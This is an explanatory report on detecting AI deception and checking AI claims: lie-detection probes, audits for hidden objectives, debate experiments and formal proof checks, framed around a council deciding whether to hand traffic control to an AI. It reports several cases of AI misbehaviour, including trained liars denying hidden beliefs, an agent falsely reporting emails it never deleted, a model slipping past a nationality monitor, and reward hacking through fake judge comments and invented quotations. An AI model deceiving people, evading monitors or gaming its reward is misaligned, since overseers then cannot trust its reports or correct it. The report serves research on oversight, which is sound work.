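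Asking a model directly whether it lied may not work either. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80% of cases when they asked follow-up questions about them. They instead followed each suspected lie with 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, or "Please pick randomly between yes and no." They reset the conversation after each question so that the answers couldn't influence one another. A simple classifier, trained on about 1,800 true and false answers from GPT-3.5, then estimated the chance of a lie from the pattern of yeses and noes.

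The researchers measured the classifier's performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier scored almost 1 on new questions of the same kind. On lies that GPT-3.5 told to achieve a goal, such as selling a dog from an unhealthy breed, it scored 0.76. When the model agreed with a wrong answer that the user had suggested, the classifier scored 0.42, worse than guessing. This rose to 0.74 when the researchers used the model's probabilities of saying yes or no instead of the words alone.

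The method seems to detect a tendency to keep lying more than the lie itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the classifier's output closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, and that the classifier could miss a lie if the model was going to be truthful afterwards. That would be a serious weakness for the council, whose system may have a reason to lie about the handover and nothing else.

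Later tests also found a larger problem with using the unrelated questions on models trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retrained the classifier for each of the newer models they examined and reported its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it correctly leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The unrelated questions scored 0.85 when the models were instructed in the prompt to lie, but 0.50 on versions of the same models that the researchers had trained to lie.

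Some newer models are easier to question directly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that when models give untruthful answers on censored subjects, asking the same model to classify its own answer detects many of the lies. Extra training in general honesty improved the results for one model but not for another. The council couldn't assume that its own system would admit lies as readily as these models, especially if doing so would mean losing the handover.

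### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes contradicts the answer. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it when asked. One of them treats every user as a woman. When a user asks it to translate a sentence into French, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female, and it uses feminine forms in the translation. When the user asks what gender it believes they are, it reasons that it knows but should deny this, and replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

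The researchers gave GPT-5.5 Pro the reasoning and answers from these models, but not any instructions that had led them to lie. They asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the model had lied, and counted a rating of 8 or more as an alarm. This method had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, the best of the four methods they compared.

However, the researchers had already discarded every example in which the reasoning didn't clearly reveal the hidden belief. The 0.82 therefore measures only how well a judge finds such evidence when it is there. A real liar's reasoning might contain no such evidence, as was usually the case in the earlier experiments on broken promises.

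Training also shapes written reasoning, and according to Shi and colleagues, it may reward explanations that sound plausible whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer. Cooney and colleagues didn't tell their models to hide anything in their reasoning, and they warn that this check may become less effective as models gain more control over what they write there.

Penalising suspicious text can make the underlying behaviour harder to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, so the discrimination continued without the words that the monitor penalised.

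A log of the system's actions can be more useful than its explanation. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, often with some pressure to misreport. They then compared each model's final reports with a log of its actions. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted searches and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted all the emails the user wanted removed. Gemini had the highest rate of deceptive reports. GPT-6 Astra had few, and Claude Opus 5 had none among the cases where an AI judge reached a clear verdict.

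The council could ask for a similar log of the city's simulations. It would show whether the system ran 10,000 futures and what happened in the 8% where deaths didn't fall, but not whether the world model was right.

### Probes of internal activity

A language model represents each piece of text as lists of numbers, one list for each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict a property of the model's output, such as dishonesty. To build one, researchers get the model to produce honest and dishonest statements, record the numbers for each, and find a weighted sum that tends to be higher for the dishonest ones. They then set a threshold, such as one that only 1% of ordinary conversations exceed, and apply the probe to new statements.

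In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that such a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found an apparent mistake in how the published code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Cooney and colleagues also built a new probe. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message, then measure its internal activity as it answers yes or no. The answer doesn't have to be true, because they train the probe partly on models that lie and then deny it. The table gives the median results for both probes and the unrelated questions.

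| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Original probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe with "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The original probe's AUROC of 0.75 on trained liars means that its scores still contain some information about which statements are lies, even though its balanced accuracy is close to chance. A different threshold might improve that accuracy, but the council has no labelled lies from the same system with which to choose one.

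Across 31 open-weight models, all of the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But this comparison covered only models that followed instructions to lie, and Cooney and colleagues don't know whether the trend holds for lies that a model learns in training.

DeLeeuw and colleagues tried a different way of reading internal activity in the party game where all 38 models lied at least once. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into thousands of "features", which another AI labels according to the texts that activate them. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in a Llama model, but none of these changes stopped it from lying about its role. Turning down the features for bananas did stop the model from mentioning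 bananas.

This suggests that the labels may be wrong, but the model's activity could still contain traces of a lie. In a separate test with 149 insider-trading prompts, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and found patterns that distinguished responses where a model made the trade from those where it refused. But several of the features that differed most concerned securities regulation and financial transactions, so they may reflect the topic of the response more than any dishonesty. The researchers call all of these results preliminary.

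### Whether the test models were lying

To measure a detector's error rates, researchers need false statements that they know are lies rather than mistakes. Smith and colleagues compare some models to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that its owner will draw the wrong conclusion, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

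One way to tell the difference is to change what the audience seems to know and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that kept whining at an obviously sceptical owner would probably be acting out of habit. Role-play raises the same doubt here as it did in the earlier experiments. Smith and colleagues add that a prompt can change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers might be sincere.

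Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of trained liars from earlier research and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. One earlier model, whose training was meant to make it treat users as women, assumed they were men 23% of the time in new situations. Cooney and colleagues' own models did better. The versions built on the newer of two Qwen models used the intended gender in 78% of new situations where it was relevant. Some of the earlier failures and successes in detecting lies may therefore have involved models that weren't lying.

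Checking a model's beliefs is also circular. To prove that a test model is lying, researchers must first find out what it believes, which already requires a way to detect the lie. Their test sets can therefore include only lies that some existing method can reveal, so nobody can measure how often detectors miss other lies.

### Searching for a planted aim

In an audit, researchers look for a lasting aim behind a model's answers instead of judging one statement at a time. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, and to deny having this aim. Cooney and colleagues consider the evidence that this model has a real hidden aim among the strongest for any such model, because it also exploited biases that its training had not rewarded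 it for exploiting.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal activity and training data. A city that buys access to an AI system over the internet could usually only talk to it too.

Even a successful audit of this kind covers an easier case than the council's. The researchers deliberately planted one aim in a model that was less capable than the best of its time. An aim that emerged by accident during training might leave fewer traces in the data, and a model that recognised the audit as a test might behave differently.

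### A reporter that imitates its teachers

Suppose the system has accurate information about the city, and the council wants to extract it directly. The council could train a "reporter", a program that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions in plain language. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why this training might not produce an honest reporter.

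The council trains the reporter on 10,000 questions about the city's junctions that human inspectors have answered. One possible reporter translates the system's information about the junctions into answers. Another answers with its prediction of what an inspector would conclude from the cameras and sensors. Both give the same answer to every question that the inspectors got right, so the council can't use those questions to tell which reporter it has trained.

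An honest reporter and one that imitates the inspectors give different answers when the inspectors are wrong. If a faulty sensor hides a series of crashes from the inspectors, the honest reporter would mention the crashes and the imitator would say that the junction is safe. Suppose the inspectors made 50 such mistakes in 10,000 training answers. The honest reporter would match 99.5% of their answers and the imitator would match 100%, so training would favour the imitator, even with more answers from the same inspectors.

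Training might still produce the honest reporter, which may be the simpler program because it doesn't need a model of how inspectors think. But imitating an inspector could be simpler if the system represents the city in a way that is very hard to put into human terms. The council could test whether the reporter is honest by training it on answers from inspectors who saw only part of the evidence, then checking it on cases where other inspectors had seen everything. This test would cover only questions that some human can answer, and the council most needs the reporter for questions that no human can answer.

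Lie-detecting probes have a similar problem. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to deceive, a probe might learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. The results for trained liars fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Smith and colleagues note that machine-learning methods developed on simple cases have often worked on harder ones, and detectors may do the same. But researchers would need reliable examples of strategic deception to test this.

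### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and gives a false alarm on 5% of honest statements. A city that uses it on 10,000 statements, of which 1% are lies, should expect 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the alarms would be correct.

The table repeats this calculation for some of the measured detectors. The probe that Zhang and colleagues tested caught only 56.8% of runs with false reports at a false alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%, even though its AUROC was 0.979, where 1 is perfect.

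| Detector | Lies it catches | False alarms on honest statements | Share of alarms that are right if 1% of statements are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 49% |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, after correction | 73.2% | 1% | 43% |
| Zhang and colleagues' probe | 56.8% | 2% | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues' probe, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 16% |

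Zhang and colleagues' results are also only a rough guide to other systems. They didn't have access to the internal activity of most of the models they tested, so they replayed the transcripts through a smaller open-weight model and applied the probe to that model's activity. They had too few real examples of concealment and evasion to train probes for them, so they added artificial ones. A report like the city's "fewer deaths in 92% of futures" is true, so a detector trained only on false statements might not flag it.

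An alarm is much more likely to be correct when the council already has a reason for suspicion. If the council puts the chance that the system is lying about the handover at 50%, an alarm from the first detector in the table raises that to 95%. This is a good reason to use detectors on a few important claims instead of on everything the system says.

The council would more often have to interpret the absence of an alarm. Cooney and colleagues' best probe result on GLM 5.1, a leading open-weight model, was a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. If the probe raised false alarms on 1% of honest statements, it would catch 83% of the lies, and the absence of an alarm would lower the council's estimate of the chance of a lie from 50% to about 15%. On models trained to lie, the best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65. At the same false alarm rate, it would catch 31% of the lies, and the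 absence of an alarm would lower the estimate only to 41%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other checks.

These figures also apply only if nobody has trained the system to avoid the detector. Cooney and colleagues didn't test a system trained that way, and a developer could train one by accident. If the developer penalises the system whenever the detector raises an alarm, the system can avoid the penalty either by telling the truth or by lying in a way that the detector misses.

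## Experiments with people judging arguments made by AIs

A council that can't tell whether the system's report is true may still be able to tell which of two AIs argues better about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs through such debates. Two AIs each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

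The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an AI facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The judge's verdict determines the AI's reward, whereas a scoring rule rewards competing forecasters according to the outcome. The AI can therefore be rewarded without waiting years for the outcome, but a poor judge makes the reward less reliable.

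### A debate about the traffic signals

Suppose the system recommends a handover by citing the misleading comparison from earlier, that the 100 junctions it controls have two-thirds fewer crashes than the others. A second AI objects that most of those junctions are quiet, and that the ten busy ones had 110 crashes last year, or 11 each, compared with 10 each under the old signals. The system replies that the ten busy junctions had only 90 crashes, or 9 each, so a handover would make busy junctions safer.

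The dispute is now about a number, and the opponent asks for a separate figure for each of the ten junctions. If the true total is 110 and the system's figures add up to 90, at least one figure must be too low. The opponent picks a junction where the system's figure is 8 crashes and argues that the police recorded 12. A councillor opens the police file for that junction and counts 12 reports, so the system loses.

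The councillor only had to read one of the ten files, and didn't have to understand confounding. If the opponent had been lying, the councillor would have seen that in the same file. Longer lists take only a little more work. Suppose the AIs disagree about how many of the 10,000 simulated futures had fewer deaths. The system gives a count for each half of the runs, the opponent disputes one of the counts, and they divide that half again. After at most 14 rounds they are arguing about a single run, since 2¹⁴ (16,384) is more than 10,000.

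Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. They also prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, debate lets a judge with limited computing power solve any problem in a class called PSPACE. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, the class of problems for which such a judge could check a single AI's answer directly.

The traffic debate works only if the opponent can point to the false figure and neither AI could have altered the police file. The opponent must also try to win, which a copy of the system with the same stake in the handover might not do. The system must also be unable to drop a losing argument and start another. In Irving and colleagues' version, a debater that switches arguments loses. This rule keeps debates short, but it makes the verdict depend on one line of argument, so an AI that chose a poor argument for a true conclusion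 would also lose.

### Questions about a hidden story

Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. The experimenters tell the adviser which answer to defend, and it is the right one half the time. An adviser this unreliable fits the city's case quite well. A system that is trying to get the handover argues for it whatever the facts are, so if the council starts at 50%, it expects the system to be right half the time.

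In earlier experiments, people debated for only one or two turns, and the debates didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. The AIs could read and quote the story, and a tool marked every quotation that matched the text exactly. The AIs wrote up to 16 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

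Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% after a debate. The debate result is close to the 89% scored in earlier research by people who could read the text. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy. When judges were wrong after a debate, it was usually because the AI defending the right answer had chosen weak quotations. When they were wrong with a single adviser, they had most often failed to get the adviser to reveal the passages that would have shown it was wrong.

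Making debaters more persuasive improved an AI judge's accuracy, but making a single adviser more persuasive reduced it. Selecting the most persuasive drafts helped advisers more when they were defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with AI judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser throughout. But when they could see everything the debaters could, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. When the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, judges did best if they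 were allowed to read it themselves. A council that can obtain the crash records, and someone able to read them, may do better using the records than judging a debate about them.

The 2024 experiments also tested an AI adviser that chose which answer to argue for. On questions where no text was hidden from the judges, it chose the right answer 84% of the time. The AI judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, the judges rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

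Whether an opponent is worth having therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a lone adviser convinces the judge 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and adding an opponent lowers this to 80% when the adviser is right and 50% when the adviser is wrong.

| How often the adviser is right | Judge's accuracy with the adviser alone | Judge's accuracy with an opponent |
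|---|---|---|
| 84% | 77% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |

Staging debates could make the council's judgments about the handover much more accurate, though it might make them slightly less accurate on routine questions in which the system has no stake.

### Disputed claims and unfamiliar science

Councillors may have strong views about traffic, unlike judges who know nothing about the story they are judging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with firm beliefs about Covid-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of those views, and asked whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. In 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, copies of GPT-4o argued from scientific sources and the judges could question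 them.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the single adviser, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. But the adviser strongly influenced the judges. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the right answer, and in 37% when it defended the wrong one. Among judges who started out right and then heard an adviser argue against them, half switched to the wrong answer.

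The judges also stated how confident they were. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Those who heard a single adviser would have done better by always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. Debate helped most among judges with mainstream beliefs, who finished 15.2 points ahead of those who heard a single adviser. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

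In a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. A much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued about scientific and technological developments that few of the participants knew well, such as supersonic air travel. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that a famous accident in 2000 happened on a test flight. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a wrong belief of this kind. Each person judged only one exchange.

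After a debate, the share of judges choosing the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. A rise as large as the one after debate would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.028), but the judges who heard debates were less accurate to begin with. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser. If those sizes are right, the final gap of about nine points is only 1.2 times its standard error, and 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

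| Study with human judges | Right answers before or without help | Right answers with a single adviser | Right answers after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Covid-19 claims | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate came out ahead in all three studies, but accuracy varied widely. The last study had the most capable debaters, so weak debaters are unlikely to explain its low accuracy. Its judges had no quotations marked as genuine, and each AI could use at most 100 words a turn.

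Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several judges. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, as 63.0% of judges were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Councillors who hear a debate might therefore do just as well to vote without discussing it. They could also consider how confident each person is, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

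### AI judges and the value of one objection

Human judges are slow and expensive, so a city might want an AI to judge routine debates. In the same study, reading debates made some models better judges and others worse. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the score of Gemma 3, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the reason using programming and logic problems in which the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One AI proposed the answer and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

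In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The council might get most of the benefit of a debate by asking a capable, independent AI for one written objection and having someone check it.

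### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the traffic debate, the opponent won because it could name a junction where the figure was false. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this by making what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that nobody can find the false one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) use prime numbers to illustrate the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A computer can quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose an AI falsely claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two primes and the ranges stop at its square root, exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent knows that the number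 isn't prime, but it can't tell which range contains the factor. If it guesses, the judge will see it attack a true claim 999 times in 1,000.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes the general difficulty in the same way, with an opponent that can only guess where the flaw is. In the city, the system might derive its forecast from 1,000 small estimates about driver behaviour, each of which looks reasonable. The opponent could have good reason to think the total is wrong and still be unable to name the bad estimate. The council can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because some true conclusions need one, and accepting every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw would reward hiding flaws.

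In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to say which is false. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. This is only 0.1 percentage points too low for the 999 true claims, so the prover gains almost nothing by challenging it. The estimate is far too high for the false claim, but the prover can't find that claim either, and pointing it out would disprove its own case. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 steps to be true and their errors are independent, a probability of 99.9% for each step gives the conclusion a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

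The same doubts would undermine an honest argument of that kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest side has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold isn't stable, but a total added up from 1,000 separate junctions is more stable because one wrong figure barely changes it. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

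Nobody can be sure that a true claim about a city has a stable argument. A simulation doesn't provide one if a small change in one uncertain input flips its result, even if the result is right. People can also make mistakes when they check an argument, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that earlier formal analyses of debate treated human judgments as correct by definition. In the traffic debate, a councillor who miscounts the police reports gives the win to the wrong side.

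### Persuasion without truth

Debate works only if true arguments are more convincing than false ones, but ordinary training rewards models for making false ones convincing. Developers commonly train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 60% of wrong answers that sound convincing and 30% of wrong answers that don't. A model that can't find the right answer can then double its approval rate by making a wrong one sound convincing. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval can make models more convincing when they are wrong.

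In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family to solve competition-style maths problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker Gemini model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. The rewards kept rising, but after a while fewer of the answers were correct. The model had learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments.

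The researchers then also trained the model as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and it stayed near its peak instead of falling. But without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, and when the judge was weaker still, it invented quotations that the judge often believed. The 2026 team thinks debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. They also expect judges to have more trouble in subjects where answers are less clear than in mathematics.

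AI can persuade people too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the human experts had prepared and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

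The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. These results concern persuasion, so they don't show whether people's beliefs became more or less accurate. But they do give the council a reason not to hear the system alone. An opposing AI can produce information just as fast, and a word limit for both would reduce the material councillors have no time to check.

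Models may still be somewhat more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports. This favours honesty if their beliefs are accurate. But in direct comparisons, the arguments they made against their own beliefs got higher ratings for quality, especially for clarity and relevance. A councillor who judges arguments by their clarity could therefore pick the side that neither AI believes.

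### Why forecasts are harder to debate

In the experiment with hidden stories, the answer was already in the text and the judges could trust the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence of this kind. They point out that without it, an AI defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell.

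When the city votes, nobody can look up how many people will die on its roads in the next five years. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that nobody reveals, which two AIs can't usefully debate. The number of road deaths will become known, unlike the result of the coin toss, but too late for the decision. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the related example of asking which of two immigration policies would benefit society more, where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

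Debate can still test whether the system has reported its simulations correctly. Irving and colleagues' method of narrowing a dispute about a simulation to a single step works only if the same inputs always give the same result. The council could arrange this by supplying the random numbers for each run. A simulated year contains about 31.5 million seconds, so the AIs would need at most 25 halvings to reach one second on which they disagree. A simple program could then check that second against the model's rules. This would expose a false report of what the model did, but it would not detect flaws in the model itself, such as leaving out pedestrians who cross against the light.

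The AIs have to argue from facts that already exist to dispute the model itself. The opponent might cite a neighbouring city where crashes rose after a similar change, and the council could check that. The system might accept the figure and reply that the other city has wider roads and faster traffic. The AIs could then agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about whether the chance of fewer deaths is 60% or 80%. The councillors would have to decide which comparison seems more relevant, and their verdict would depend on the debaters' skill and on what the councillors already believed.

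None of these experiments asked people to judge a forecast. The Covid-19 claims are probably a better guide than the hidden stories, because judges couldn't settle them with a single quotation, although scientists had already settled them. If the council judged a debate about the handover with the same 70% accuracy, whichever side was right, a verdict in favour would raise its confidence from 50% to 70%, which is still below the 75% it needs.

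The council could ask the two AIs to find a question they disagree on that can be answered sooner, such as how many injury crashes there will be at ten busy junctions over the next three months. If the system expects 20 and its opponent expects 40, the count will probably be clearly closer to one forecast than the other. The AIs could still argue about whether three months at ten junctions is good evidence for five years across the whole city.

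## Cases in which AI claims were checked against outside evidence

Debating the handover doesn't produce new facts, so the council eventually needs evidence from outside the AI. In the five cases below, people tested an AI's claim, or a company's claim about its AI, against something the AI didn't control. The evidence often settled a narrower question than the one people cared about.

### Proofs that a computer can check

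On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The claim comes from OpenAI, which sells models and benefits if people think they can do research.

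The strongest outside evidence came from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step, regardless of how convincing the writing is. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and readers had only the manuscripts for the rest.

Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of 722 mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. It is unclear who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI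 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, but the share with errors could be higher because few people had read them by then. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

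OpenAI had been more careful with an earlier, smaller release. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company said it had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

When a computer checks a Lean proof, it checks only the theorem written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that this is the theorem the company announced. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Problems. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit objects that the Lean code establishes a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless the proof also shows certain other properties. If he is right, the announcement is misleading even if every step of the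 proof is valid.

The written proof can also differ from the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression is 1 and the factored one is −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

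Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper is stronger than the corresponding estimate in the Lean code. They claim only that the Lean check doesn't show the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

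When the formal statement is short and well known, outsiders can check a huge proof quickly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several proof checkers by the next day. They needed to read only the statement and the definitions behind it to know what the code proves. Understanding the argument will take them much longer. AI-written proofs can also contain a lot of padding. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found that 40% of the measured proofs from OpenAI's library were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library.

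A valid proof also doesn't show how the AI found it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and Sutherland says people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. If each family of results answers one problem, the release covers about 9% of the problems posed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI chose the results it considered significant.

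The city would have the same problem. A program could confirm that fewer people died in 9,200 of the 10,000 simulated futures, but not the claim that matters, which is that the handover would make the roads safer.

### Questions whose answers the graders already had

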